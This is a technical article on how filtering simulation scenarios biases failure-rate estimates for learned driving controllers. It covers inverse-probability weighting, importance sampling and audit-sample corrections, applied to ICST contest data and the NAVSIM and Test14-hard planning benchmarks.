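# Bias in failure-rate estimates when simulation scenarios are filtered before execution

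## How leaving scenarios out changes a failure rate

In simulation testing, engineers run a control system inside a computer model of its surroundings and record whether it fails. They often use this method to test learned controllers, whose driving, flying or movement decisions come wholly or partly from a trained model, such as a neural network that steers a car from camera images. Each run starts from a scenario, which specifies the road shape, traffic, weather and starting state. A failure is a breach of a stated safety property, such as the requirement that the car stay in its lane. Engineers calculate a failure rate from many runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes this rate as important for acceptance and certification.

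Exhaustive testing on real roads is costly, impractical and dangerous (*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, 2026). Mathematical proof is rarely possible either. Engineers can sometimes verify a small neural network from its weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for that, according to Corso and colleagues. So testers treat the controller as a black box, run it through scenarios and observe what happens.

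Simulation costs less than crashing real cars, but it is still expensive. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), the report of a contest for self-driving-car testing tools, identifies cost as generally the greatest limit on simulators, because runs take a long time and often need expensive hardware. When failures are rare, most of that money goes to runs in which nothing fails.

To save simulation time, testers score the scenarios before running them and drop those they expect the controller to pass. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a recurrent neural network that selects roads likely to make a lane-keeping car fail. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues more generally for keeping only the most critical scenarios. This is a sensible way to use a limited testing budget, but dividing the failures by the runs then gives a biased estimate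 of the controller's failure rate, because the runs leave out scenarios it was expected to pass.

### The true rate and its two usual substitutes

Write x for a scenario. The target distribution is the distribution of scenarios over which the tester wants to state a failure rate, perhaps the mix of roads and traffic that a delivery van meets in a year. Let f(x) be the probability that the controller fails in scenario x. With a simulator that gives the same result every time, f(x) is 0 or 1; simulators are prone to random variation, so f(x) can also lie in between. The true failure rate is the average of f over the target distribution:

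p = E[f(x)]

The value of p describes how the controller performs in the simulator, so even a perfect estimate of it would not show whether the simulator resembles the road.

Let s(x) be the selection probability, the chance that scenario x passes the filter and is run. A hard filter is a deterministic rule that sets s(x) to 1 for some scenarios and 0 for the others. A randomised filter gives every scenario a known selection probability above zero.

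Now draw one scenario from the target distribution. The chance that it gets a run is E[s]. The chance that it gets a run and fails is E[s f], provided the filter decides before the run and on the scenario alone. The kept rate, which is failures divided by scenarios actually run, therefore settles at E[s f] / E[s] as the runs pile up. Subtract p to get its bias:

E[s f] / E[s] − E[f] = (E[s f] − E[s] E[f]) / E[s] = Cov(s, f) / E[s]

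The covariance is positive when scenarios with a high selection probability also tend to have a high failure probability. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same identity for surveys, with a record of who actually answered in place of s. In that form the identity is algebraic and holds exactly for any sample, including one chosen by a fixed rule. The sign of the covariance gives the direction of the error. A filter is meant to run the scenarios that fail, so a good filter has a positive covariance and produces a kept rate that is too high.

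The other practice is to count every skipped scenario as a pass and divide the observed failures by the total number of scenarios. This skipped-as-pass rate converges to E[s f], which is lower than p by E[(1 − s) f], the share of all scenarios that were skipped but would have failed. It can therefore overestimate p only through sampling error.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of scenarios are easy and the controller fails in 0.1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it fails in 10% of those. The overall failure rate is then p = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.09%. A randomised filter keeps 5% of the easy scenarios and 90% of the hard ones. For 200,000 scenarios drawn from the target distribution, the expected counts are as follows.

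| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios drawn | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures if every scenario ran | 180 | 2,000 | 2,180 |
| Scenarios the filter keeps | 9,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| Failures observed | 9 | 1,800 | 1,809 |
| Observed failures, each multiplied by 1/s | 180 | 2,000 | 2,180 |

The kept rate is 1,809 / 27,000, or 6.7%, about six times the true rate. The skipped-as-pass rate is 1,809 / 200,000, or 0.90%, which is 17% too low because the filter skipped 17% of the failures. Two teams using the same simulator, controller and filter could each publish a different one of these numbers as the failure rate.

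The kept rate can rank controllers in the wrong order, so it isn't safe for comparing them even when an overestimate would be acceptable. Suppose a second controller fails in 2% of easy scenarios and 2% of hard ones, nearly twice the first controller's true failure rate. With the same filter, its kept rate is 2%, against 6.7% for the first controller, so the worse controller appears to fail less than a third as often. The skipped-as-pass rate also gets the order wrong, at 0.27% against 0.90%. Both statistics mostly measure performance on hard scenarios, but most of the second controller's failures are in easy ones.

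More runs narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value but don't remove the bias. With 27,000 runs, the usual 95% interval around the kept rate is about 6.4% to 7.0%. Meng writes of the same problem in surveys that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He expresses the error as the product of the correlation between entering the sample and the outcome, a term that depends only on the fraction sampled, and the standard deviation of the outcome. For people who said in a large 2016 survey that they would vote for Donald Trump, he estimated that correlation at about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, are only about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

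In the worked example, the correlation between getting a run and failing is about 0.21, some forty times larger than in the survey. This is expected, because the filter's designers wanted the correlation and the survey's designers did not. Another way to compare the two is to find the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value). *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes this measure, which also comes from Meng, as a bias-aware effective sample size. For the kept rate from 27,000 filtered runs, it is between three and four runs.

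### Weighting each failure by 1/s

The last row of the table is the remedy. An easy scenario had a 5% chance of a run, so each easy failure stands for twenty; a hard failure stands for 1/0.9, or 1.11. Nine easy failures become 180, the 1,800 hard ones become 2,000, and 2,180 / 200,000 gives back 1.09%. This is inverse-probability weighting, and the estimator carries the names of the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952:

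p̂ = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / s(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of scenarios drawn, the sum runs over those the filter kept, and Yᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. A scenario enters the sum with probability s(x) and is weighted by 1/s(x), so s cancels and the expected value of the estimate is E[f]. The tester needs the actual selection probabilities. If the filter kept 5% of the easy scenarios but the log lists 10%, each failure among them gets half the correct weight.

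Now suppose the filter drops every easy scenario but otherwise behaves as before. The tester sees 1,800 hard failures, weights them up to 2,000, and reports 1.00%. The missing 0.09 points are the easy failures. Weighting can't recover them, because a weight multiplies observed failures and no easy failures were observed. The data would look the same whether the controller never failed on an easy scenario or failed on half of them. Going by the runs alone, p could be anything from 1% to 91%. Most testers would rule out the upper end of that range, but they would have to rely on prior belief about easy scenarios or on an audit sample (a random sample of the skipped scenarios that they run anyway).

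### The same thing as importance sampling

Importance sampling reaches this estimator by another route. Instead of drawing scenarios from the target distribution and throwing some away, the tester draws them from a different distribution, the proposal distribution, under which failures are more common. Let π(x) be the density of scenario x under the target distribution and q(x) its density under the proposal. The importance weight is w(x) = π(x) / q(x), and the estimate from n runs is

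p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) Yᵢ

This estimate is unbiased because scenario x is drawn with density q(x) and contributes f(x) π(x) / q(x) on average. The expectation integrates the product of the two, so q cancels and leaves the integral of f(x) π(x), which is p.

A randomised filter is a case of importance sampling. The scenarios that pass it have density q(x) = π(x) s(x) / E[s], so their importance weight is E[s] / s(x). In the worked example, the weight is 2.7 for an easy scenario and 0.15 for a hard one, and the estimated failure rate is (9 × 2.7 + 1,800 × 0.15) / 27,000, which is again 1.09%. The Horvitz–Thompson form divides by the number of scenarios drawn and the importance sampling form by the number run; otherwise they are the same sum.

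Both rest on the support condition, which requires that every scenario that can fail and can occur under the target distribution also has a chance of being run. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, writes it as q(x) > 0 wherever f(x) π(x) is not zero. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states it in terms of regions, requiring the proposal's support to contain the failure domain. A hard filter meets the condition only if the controller never fails in a scenario the filter drops, which is usually unknown for a learned controller. A proposal can also meet the condition but give some failure region so little probability that no feasible number of runs is likely to sample it.

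Sometimes the tester cannot compute the weights in full. Perhaps the log gives s(x) only up to an unknown constant, or nobody kept a count of the discarded scenarios, so that E[s] is unknown. The self-normalised estimator gets round this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

p̃ = Σ w(xᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

In the self-normalised estimate, any unknown constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. However, as Owen notes, the support condition is stricter. q must be positive wherever π is, including where the controller never fails, because the denominator has to represent the whole target distribution. If the controller never fails in easy scenarios, the earlier filter that drops all of them leaves the ordinary weighted estimate correct, at 1.00%. The self-normalised estimate is 10%, the failure rate among hard scenarios, because its denominator includes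 no easy ones.

The self-normalised estimator is also slightly biased in small samples, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. In the extreme case of a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is the outcome of that run, so its average is the uncorrected kept rate of 6.7%. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reports that with n runs the bias typically shrinks like 1/n and the standard error like 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible with many runs but can be substantial at low or intermediate n. In the worked example, the leading term of the bias is about 2.3/n percentage points, so at 100 runs the bias is about 0.02 points and the standard error is 0.64 points.

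### What a plain random sample costs

All this weighting would be needless if testers could afford to draw scenarios from the target distribution and run every one. With n such runs the variance of the observed failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. The useful yardstick is the relative error, meaning the standard error divided by the true failure rate, since an error of 0.1 points is trivial when p is 20% and ruinous when p is 0.01%. For small p,

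relative error = √((1 − p) / (n p)) ≈ 1 / √(n p)

The expected number of failures in n runs is np. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/p runs. At p = 1.09%, that is about 9,000 runs, which many teams could manage. At one failure in a million, it is about 100 million runs. Owen works through the case of p = 10⁻⁹, which needs about 10¹¹ samples. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) states the general rule for engineering reliability that the number of runs needed for any fixed relative error grows like 1/p.

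Showing only that p is below some limit takes fewer runs than estimating p, and the number needed also grows in proportion to the inverse of the limit. A controller that fails in 0.1% of scenarios gets through 3,000 random ones without a failure about 5% of the time, so a clean record over 3,000 runs is fair evidence that p is below 0.1%. Corso and colleagues give a looser bound for a clean record, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a number of runs that grows with the inverse square of the limit. For the same limit and confidence, it requires about 1.8 million runs. The exact binomial calculation, which gives the 3,000 figure, is therefore the better choice when simulation is expensive.

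### How much a weighted sample is worth

Filtering scenarios and weighting the results can give a more precise failure rate than a plain sample of the same size, without biasing it. In the worked example, the weighted estimate from 27,000 runs has a standard error of 0.038 percentage points, a relative error of 3.5%. Plain sampling would have a relative error of 5.8% with the same number of runs, and would need around 74,000 runs to reach 3.5%.

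The number 74,000 is an effective sample size: the number of equally weighted runs, drawn from the target distribution, that would give roughly the precision of the weighted sample. Since its exact value depends on variances that nobody knows in advance, practitioners nearly always use a shortcut that needs only the weights:

effective sample size ≈ (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight is much larger than the others. Corso and colleagues recommend treating a low value as a sign of a poor proposal. This worked well in an example from Owen, which estimates the probability that a ten-step software project planned to take 15 days takes more than 70 when the duration of each step is random. The first proposal quadrupled every step's average duration. With 10,000 samples, the effective sample size was 4.9, and a single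 sample had 43% of the weight.

For failure rates, though, the shortcut can be badly off. In the worked example, it equates the self-normalised estimate, the one it was meant for, to about 11,000 plain runs, when the estimate is as precise as about 70,000. Elvira and colleagues trace such errors to the formula's derivation, in which the outcome drops out. The formula therefore returns the same figure whatever the tester is trying to estimate, and that figure can never exceed n, even when a good proposal does better than plain sampling. In Owen's project example, the gap is larger. A better proposal lengthened only the four steps on the critical path, and with 200,000 samples the shortcut gave 7,470, even though the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

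The shortcut can also mislead in the other direction. Elvira and colleagues consider a proposal identical to the target, so that every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n. As the event of interest becomes rarer, the relative error grows without limit, but the effective sample size stays at n. For example, a thousand plain runs of a controller that fails once in a million scenarios have an effective sample size of one thousand, but will almost certainly contain no failures.

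One repair they suggest is to include the outcome, which for a failure rate means applying the formula to the failures only. In the worked example, the 1,809 observed failures then count as about 816 equally weighted ones, which gives a relative error of 1/√816, or 3.5%, the same as before. The nine easy failures supply 8% of the estimate but 62% of its variance, so the estimate would change noticeably if chance had produced five or fourteen of them instead. If the filter kept 0.5% of easy scenarios instead of 5%, the sample would probably contain one easy failure or none, and a single one would have a weight of 200. Owen describes a standard protection, which is to draw a fixed share of the scenarios, say a tenth, directly from the target distribution and compute the weights from the resulting mixture. No weight can then exceed ten. For a randomised filter, setting a minimum value for s(x)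 limits the weights in the same way.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that testers often treat as one. In falsification, testers look for any scenario that makes the controller fail. In most-likely-failure analysis, they look for the failure with the highest probability under the target distribution. In failure probability estimation, they estimate p. Most filters come from falsification. In the contest described in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, for instance, tools must select the test cases that reveal as many faults as possible, and for that goal running an easy scenario is nearly a waste.

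The two aims lead to different filters even when both parties know exactly how often each kind of scenario fails. With a budget of 27,000 runs in the worked example, a tester who wants to find failures should run all 20,000 hard scenarios, for about 2,000 failures, and spend the remaining 7,000 runs on easy ones. A tester who wants to estimate p should minimise the variance of the weighted estimate, which means minimising E[f/s] for a fixed E[s]. The optimal s(x) is proportional to the square root of f(x). Since hard scenarios fail a hundred times as often as easy ones, their selection probability should be ten times as high, about 71% against 7.1%. This filter produces only about 1,430 failures, but it gives the better estimate of p.

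Many falsification methods select scenarios without known probabilities. *SimFusion* (2026), a recent testing method for automated driving, generates new scenarios from earlier ones, favouring those with higher fitness scores, so the search moves towards increasingly critical situations. It returns the scenarios that caused failures, which is useful to a developer who needs to fix the controller. But the probability that the search reaches a given scenario depends on everything it ran before and is hard to write down, so there is no s(x) to divide by. The fraction of runs that fail would then depend at least as much on the search as on the controller.

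## Road tests skipped by a safe-or-unsafe classifier

In most filtered testing, nobody learns how often the skipped scenarios would have failed. The 2025 contest for self-driving-car testing tools at ICST, a software-testing conference, is an exception because its organisers already had a recorded result for every test. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* describes 36 suites totalling 32,580 road tests. For each suite, the organisers gave every tool 80% of the tests to prepare with and asked it to choose from the other 20%. Five tools took part, and the organisers added a random selector that kept each test with probability one half.

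Each test is a flat, empty road in BeamNG.tech, a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics. The car passes if it reaches the end of the road without leaving its lane. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the same data, identifies the driver as the one supplied with the simulator. This driver knows the road's layout in advance and doesn't steer by camera, according to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022). That makes failures easier to predict, because the selectors also have the road's shape before the run. A neural driver that steers by camera could also fail because of shadows or worn lane markings, and a selector that uses only the road's shape would miss those failures.

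### Predicting a failure from the shape of the road

Birchler and colleagues built an early selector, SDC-Scissor, which summarises each road in a few numbers, such as its length, its number of turns and its tightest radius. A standard classifier then labels the road safe or unsafe. These summaries omit the order of the bends. That order matters because a car can easily take a sharp bend near the start, before it has picked up speed, but may run off the road at a gentle bend after a long straight.

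ITS4SDC, the selector described in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, keeps the road's segments in order. It joins the 197 points that define a road into 196 short segments and records each segment's length and its change of direction from the previous one. It sets the first angle to zero so that the road's orientation has no effect. A recurrent network with 220 cells reads the sequence in both directions, since the driver slows down for bends that are still ahead. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the tool treats as the probability of a pass. The tool skips the road if this number is above 0.5 and selects it otherwise. The same road always gets the same decision, so this is a hard filter.

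The developers trained the network on 10,000 roads, of which 3,853 made the car fail. In cross-validation it classified 87% of roads correctly, and 88% of the roads it labelled safe were safe. The other 12% made the car fail, and a tester using this filter would miss those failures.

### One driver, several failure rates

The contest's fault-to-selection ratio is the number of failures divided by the number of tests selected, so it is the same as the kept rate. The first two columns of figures below are reported averages over the 36 suites, and the rest are calculated. A suite has 905 tests on average, so the part used for evaluation has about 181, and about 69 of those fail at the random selector's failure rate.

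| Selector | Tests run | Kept rate | Failures found | Skipped-as-pass rate | Failure rate among skipped tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.2 | 38% | 33 | 18% | 38% |
| DETOUR | 68.4 | 47% | 32 | 18% | 33% |
| CertiFail | 47.7 | 52% | 25 | 14% | 33% |
| Graph Selector | 72.3 | 54% | 39 | 21% | 28% |
| DRVN | 14.0 | 74% | 10 | 6% | 35% |
| ITS4SDC | 67.8 | 80% | 55 | 30% | 12% |

All six rows describe the same driving on the same suites. Someone who saw only ITS4SDC's results would conclude that the car leaves its lane on 80% of these roads. The random selector's figure of 38% is accurate. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024), the paper that released the tests, reports 12,654 failures in 32,580 runs, or 38.8%.

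The skipped-as-pass rates are all too low, and the error tends to be larger when a tool selects fewer tests. ITS4SDC finds about 55 of the 69 failures, so its skipped-as-pass rate of 30% is close to the true rate. DRVN runs only 14 tests per suite, and its skipped-as-pass rate is 6%. The tests DRVN skips fail 35% of the time, almost as often as a test picked at random. Its kept rate of 74% is therefore not evidence that the skipped tests rarely fail.

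The calculated columns are approximate because they multiply averages taken over suites of different sizes, one of which has only 47 tests. The error in the number of failures found is at most about one test for both ITS4SDC and DRVN, because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages by at most the product of the two standard deviations. The last column is less certain. Using SensoDat's overall failure rate instead of the random selector's raises the estimated failure rate of the tests that ITS4SDC skips from 12% to about 14%. Results also vary widely between suites, with the random selector's kept rate ranging from 22% to 56%.

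### Why weighting fails and an audit works

Inverse-probability weighting can't correct the bias from a hard filter such as ITS4SDC, because every selected test has a weight of 1. It gives 30%, the failure rate when skipped tests are counted as passes, or, in its self-normalised form, 80%, the failure rate among the tests that were run. The runs alone are consistent with any failure rate from 30%, if every skipped test would pass, to 93%, if every one would fail.

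The missing quantity is the failure rate among the skipped tests, which an audit sample can estimate. Suppose a suite has N tests. The filter runs K of them, of which F fail, and skips the other S = N − K. The tester then audits m of the skipped tests and finds a failures. The two-stratum estimator adds the failures counted in the first group to those projected for the second:

p̂ = (F + S × a/m) / N

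The audit in effect turns the hard filter into a randomised one. Each skipped test has a selection probability of m/S, so each audited failure gets a weight of S/m. For an average ITS4SDC suite, with 68 tests run and 113 skipped, an audit of 20 skipped tests would typically find two or three failures, giving an estimated failure rate of 37% or 40%, close to the true 38%.

Since the tester ran every test in the first group, the only sampling error comes from the audit. With r = a/m, the standard error is

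SE = (S/N) × √( (1 − m/S) × r(1 − r)/(m − 1) )

which comes to about 4.2 percentage points in this example. That is the error in the failure rate of this suite. If the suite is itself a random sample from the target distribution and the tester wants the rate for that distribution, the squared standard error grows by p(1 − p)/N, and the total here is about 5.5 points.

Birchler and colleagues in effect audited every skipped road. In a six-hour experiment, SDC-Scissor ran 405 roads that it predicted would fail and stored 309 that it predicted were safe, which the researchers ran afterwards to measure the tool's accuracy. The kept rate was 65% (265 failures in 405 runs). The published accuracy figures imply that about 58 of the 309 skipped roads also failed, which gives a two-stratum estimate of (265 + 58) / 714, or 45%. A second version, which retrained itself as results came in, ran 378 roads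 and skipped 588. Its kept rate was 68%, and its skipped roads failed 30% of the time, against 19% for the first version. The two-stratum estimate is again 45%, even though the two filters skipped quite different shares of the failures. An unfiltered run of the same length had 195 failures in 472 roads, or 41%, and the difference from 45% is within sampling error.

Even with an audit, the filter is an inefficient way to estimate the failure rate. ITS4SDC's 68 tests plus an audit of 20 make 88 runs, the number the random selector used. A plain random sample of 88 tests from the suite has a standard error of 3.7 points, slightly better than the filter with its audit, but it finds only 33 failures, while the filter and audit together find about 57. A tester who cares only about the rate can do better than both by using the classifier to sort the tests into predicted failures and predicted passes,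 then sampling at random from each group. Running 33 predicted failures and 55 predicted passes reduces the standard error to 2.7 points for the same 88 runs.

### When no audited test fails

If every audited test passes, r is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. The tester needs an upper limit instead. The rule that gave 3,000 clean runs for a limit of 0.1% applies here too: m clean audit runs put the failure rate among skipped tests below about 3/m with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/m)ᵐ is close to 5%. The failure rate of the whole suite is then at most

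F/N + (S/N) × 3/m

Another of Birchler and colleagues' experiments, which used a pool with few dangerous roads, provides realistic numbers. Over 30 rounds, their classifier selected 300 tests, of which 40 failed, and rejected 559, of which 10 failed. Treated as one suite, these tests have a true failure rate of 5.8%. An audit of 50 rejected tests would find no failures about 40% of the time, and the tester could then report a failure rate between 4.7% and 8.6%. Reducing the audit's contribution to the upper limit to less than one percentage point would require nearly 200 audited tests, all without a failure.

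A tester needs about three million audit runs without a failure to show that skipped scenarios fail less than once in a million runs, which is as many as an unfiltered set would need. The filter therefore reduces the number of simulations only to the extent that the tester can tolerate uncertainty about the skipped scenarios.

### A skipped-test failure rate does not carry over

The evidence is against reusing one audit for other pools, or relying on the classifier's published error rate instead of an audit. In the pool just described, 2% of the rejected tests failed. When Birchler and colleagues applied the same type of classifier to a pool in which 70% of the tests were failures, 37% of the rejected tests failed. The classifier was not much worse at recognising dangerous roads, but they made up a larger share of the second pool, so it missed more of them.

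ITS4SDC has the same problem even when the share of failures barely changes. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* reports a second validation on 3,559 roads from the SDC-Scissor project, which were made with the same road generator and driver settings. The car failed on 29% of the roads that the network labelled safe, and on 37% of all the roads. A tester who filtered this second set and corrected the result with the 12% from the first would have estimated a failure rate of about 27% instead of 37%. The cause may be overfitting or the simulator, since Birchler and colleagues created this set for a newer version of BeamNG.tech that was incompatible with their older data.

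Birchler and colleagues also tested a more careful driving program, which failed on 19% of its roads. Even with a classifier trained on that program's own results, it failed on 15% of the roads labelled safe, so the filter did little better than chance. They found that classifiers generally do worse on a driving program other than the one they were trained on. Developers retrain learned controllers often, and each new version may fail on different roads, so a tester should draw a new audit sample for each version.

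### What the contests reward

The contest ranked tools by simulation time per failure and by the fault-to-selection ratio, among other measures. None of these measures counts the failures a tool misses. A tool that selected only one test would score 100% on the ratio if that test failed, and DRVN comes second on the ratio while finding about 15% of the failures. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a few failing roads to study. But the random selector, which came last on both measures, is the only entry whose failure rate among selected tests estimates how often the car fails.

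In 2026 the organisers changed the task from selecting tests to ordering a whole suite with the likely failures first. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) reports on four new tools. The main score is the average percentage of faults detected, which is higher when failing tests come earlier and about 0.5 for a random order. The best tool, RoadFury, scored 0.80. If the suites fail at SensoDat's overall rate, a perfect ordering would score only about 0.81, so RoadFury puts nearly every failure ahead of nearly every pass. It is hard to know how well RoadFury would do on new roads, because the organisers drew the suites from SensoDat, which anyone can download and train on.

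The order of the tests doesn't affect the failure rate if the tester runs the whole suite. But a tester who stops when the budget runs out has applied a hard filter, with the cut-off at the last test run. With an ordering as good as RoadFury's, the failure rate in the first quarter of the suite would be close to 100%. The same correction applies as before, with the audit drawn from the tests below the cut-off.

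The developers of ITS4SDC made the same change in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026), which ranks roads by predicted failure probability. Their tool averaged 0.79 in a sister contest, but *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) notes that this average covers only the 5,941 of 41,600 suites for which the tool produced a valid ordering. This is a selection effect in the evaluation. If the tool tends to crash on suites that are hard to order, 0.79 is too high, but we can't tell from the published averages whether it does.

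### Roads that never entered the suites

Even the 38.8% failure rate comes from an unusual set of roads, because three search programs generated the SensoDat tests to make the car fail. One of them, Frenetic, evolves roads that bring the car as close as possible to the edge. The driver's settings affect the failure rate at least as much. With the same simulator, Birchler and colleagues recorded failures on 26% of roads for a cautious setting, 45% for a moderate one and 96% for a reckless one. Nobody has specified a distribution of real roads that these suites represent, so there is no target density for computing importance weights.

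The researchers also removed roads before and after simulation. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* reports that only 3,559 of the 5,971 roads in the second data set were valid. Removing roads that overlap themselves does no harm if the target distribution contains none. But the contest rules also exclude overly sharp turns, which exist on real mountain roads, and Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the data contain no intersections or roundabouts. These exclusions violate the support condition for any target distribution that includes these features. Auditing the skipped tests would not help, because they do not include the excluded roads.

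Deleting runs after seeing their results is more troublesome. ITS4SDC's developers removed from their data some roads on which the car had passed by reversing or turning abruptly to reach a nearby finish. This was reasonable because the car had not followed the road, but removing only passes raises the failure rate. Birchler and colleagues discarded tests whose result changed from one run to the next, which made up between 1% and 5% of the total depending on how they defined a failure. The average should include those roads too, each with its own failure rate.

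## Test sets chosen by how a reference driver performs

Testers can let another driver attempt every scenario first and keep the ones it handles badly, instead of training a classifier to predict failures. This reference driver may be a simple program, a strong planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path) or the person who drove during the recording. NAVSIM and Test14-hard, two common benchmarks for learned planners, contain scenarios chosen this way. UN Regulation 157 applies a related idea to safety approval, using a model of a careful human driver to separate collisions the car should have prevented from those it could not have prevented.

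Both benchmarks report an average score instead of a failure rate. The bias formula for the kept rate still applies if the score replaces the failure probability.

### A trivial driver and a recorded human

*NAVSIM* (2024) starts from OpenScene, which contains 120 hours of real driving sampled twice a second. A planner receives the sensor data at the start of a scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), a safe time to collision (5) and comfort (2). Hitting a static object halves the score, and leaving the drivable area or causing a collision with another road user reduces it to 0.

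In much of the recorded driving, the car stands still or goes straight. A constant-velocity driver, which holds its speed and heading, averages 79% on the whole collection, against 91% for the human. The benchmark's designers therefore drop every scene in which the constant-velocity driver scores above 80%. They also drop scenes in which the human scores below 80%, to make sure an acceptable solution exists and to remove faulty annotations, such as misplaced outlines of other vehicles. This leaves 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. On the filtered scenes, the constant-velocity driver averages 22% and the human 95%.

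These averages imply that the filter kept at most 27% of the scenes in the collection. Even if the constant-velocity driver had scored 100% on every dropped scene, keeping more than that would have put its overall average below 79%. A score on the test set therefore measures performance on a minority of the recorded driving.

Dropping the trivial scenes probably lowers a learned planner's average score, since it would pass most of them too, while dropping the scenes that the human failed probably raises it, since many contain labelling errors or real difficulties. TransFuser, a fairly small network that combines camera and lidar data, scores 84% on the filtered test set, but this does not measure its performance on ordinary driving. Also testing it on a random sample of the dropped scenes would provide an estimate, and four-second simulations need little enough compute to make this practical.

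The filter also affects the human's own score. A collision or a departure from the road limits a scene's score to 0.5, and an unsafe time to collision limits it to 7/12, or about 0.58, both below the 0.8 threshold. The selection rule therefore guarantees the human's perfect marks for these three criteria on the test set, so those marks don't measure how well people drive.

This matters when a planner approaches the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6% for its planner, DrivoR, against 94.8% for the human, and describes this as close to human-level performance. DrivoR makes more progress than the human (91.6% against 87.5%) and loses points mainly on collisions, road departures and time to collision, the metrics on which the filter had removed every human failure. The benchmark understates DrivoR's performance relative to the human if most of the removed scenes showed real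 driving errors, but the comparison is roughly fair if most were labelling errors. Checking which is the case would require inspecting a sample of those scenes.

### The worst fifth for one planner

Test14-hard is a set of scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built it by running PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner, on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type in which it scored worst. The paper also built Test14-random, with 20 randomly chosen scenarios of each type. This selection should give 280 hard scenarios, but *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports 272, and over 200 in the random set. *VLMPlanner* (2025) also keeps the 20 worst of 100 for the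 same family of planner, but chooses separate sets for simulation and for comparison with the recorded path.

Cheng and colleagues scored the same planners on both sets, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each run lasts 15 seconds, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car using IDM, a simple car-following formula.

| Planner | Random, replayed traffic | Hard, replayed traffic | Random, reactive traffic | Hard, reactive traffic |
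|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 90.05 | 65.07 | 91.64 | 75.18 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned part) | 90.20 | 65.95 | 91.56 | 75.79 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 70.39 | 56.16 | 72.42 | 62.26 |
| GameFormer (learned, with rule-based refinement) | 80.80 | 66.59 | 79.31 | 68.83 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 69.66 | 49.47 | 67.54 | 52.16 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 86.48 | 72.68 | 80.59 | 61.70 |

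With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores 3.6 points higher than PlanTF on the random set and 7.6 points lower on the hard one. PDM-Hybrid's score drops by almost the same amount as PDM-Closed's between the two sets. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), which introduced both PDM planners, explains that PDM-Hybrid combines the rule-based PDM-Closed with a learned forecaster, so it usually fails in the scenarios where PDM-Closed fails.

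The random set can be used to estimate what Test14-hard leaves out. Both come from the same public test data, so the random set's average approximates the average over all 1,400 scenarios. Test14-hard is the fifth of those scenarios on which PDM-Closed scores worst. PDM-Closed loses about 10 points per scenario overall and 35 on Test14-hard, which therefore accounts for about 70% of its lost points. The same calculation for PlanTF gives about 40%, so most of its lost points are in scenarios that Test14-hard excludes. On those excluded scenarios, the implied averages are 96 for PDM-Closed and 90 for PlanTF. These figures are rough because the random set is small.

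Cheng and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that rule-based planners struggle to generalise to rare situations and that PlanTF generalises better. Selection explains the reversal at least partly, and the rest of their table doesn't fit their claim well. IDM is also rule-based, but its score falls by 14.2 points with replayed traffic, about as much as PlanTF's. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed stays ahead on the hard set, and its lead over PlanTF grows from 11.1 to 13.5 points. The published selection rule doesn't specify the type of traffic. If the selection runs used replayed traffic, that would help explain why the reversal appears only with replayed traffic.

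*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a hard test set with added traffic and obstacles. It is a useful comparison because its scenarios were chosen without reference to PDM-Closed's failures. PDM-Closed scores 42 on interPlan, down from 92 on common scenarios, but it is still the best planner in the study, so its competitors clearly have trouble with rare situations too.

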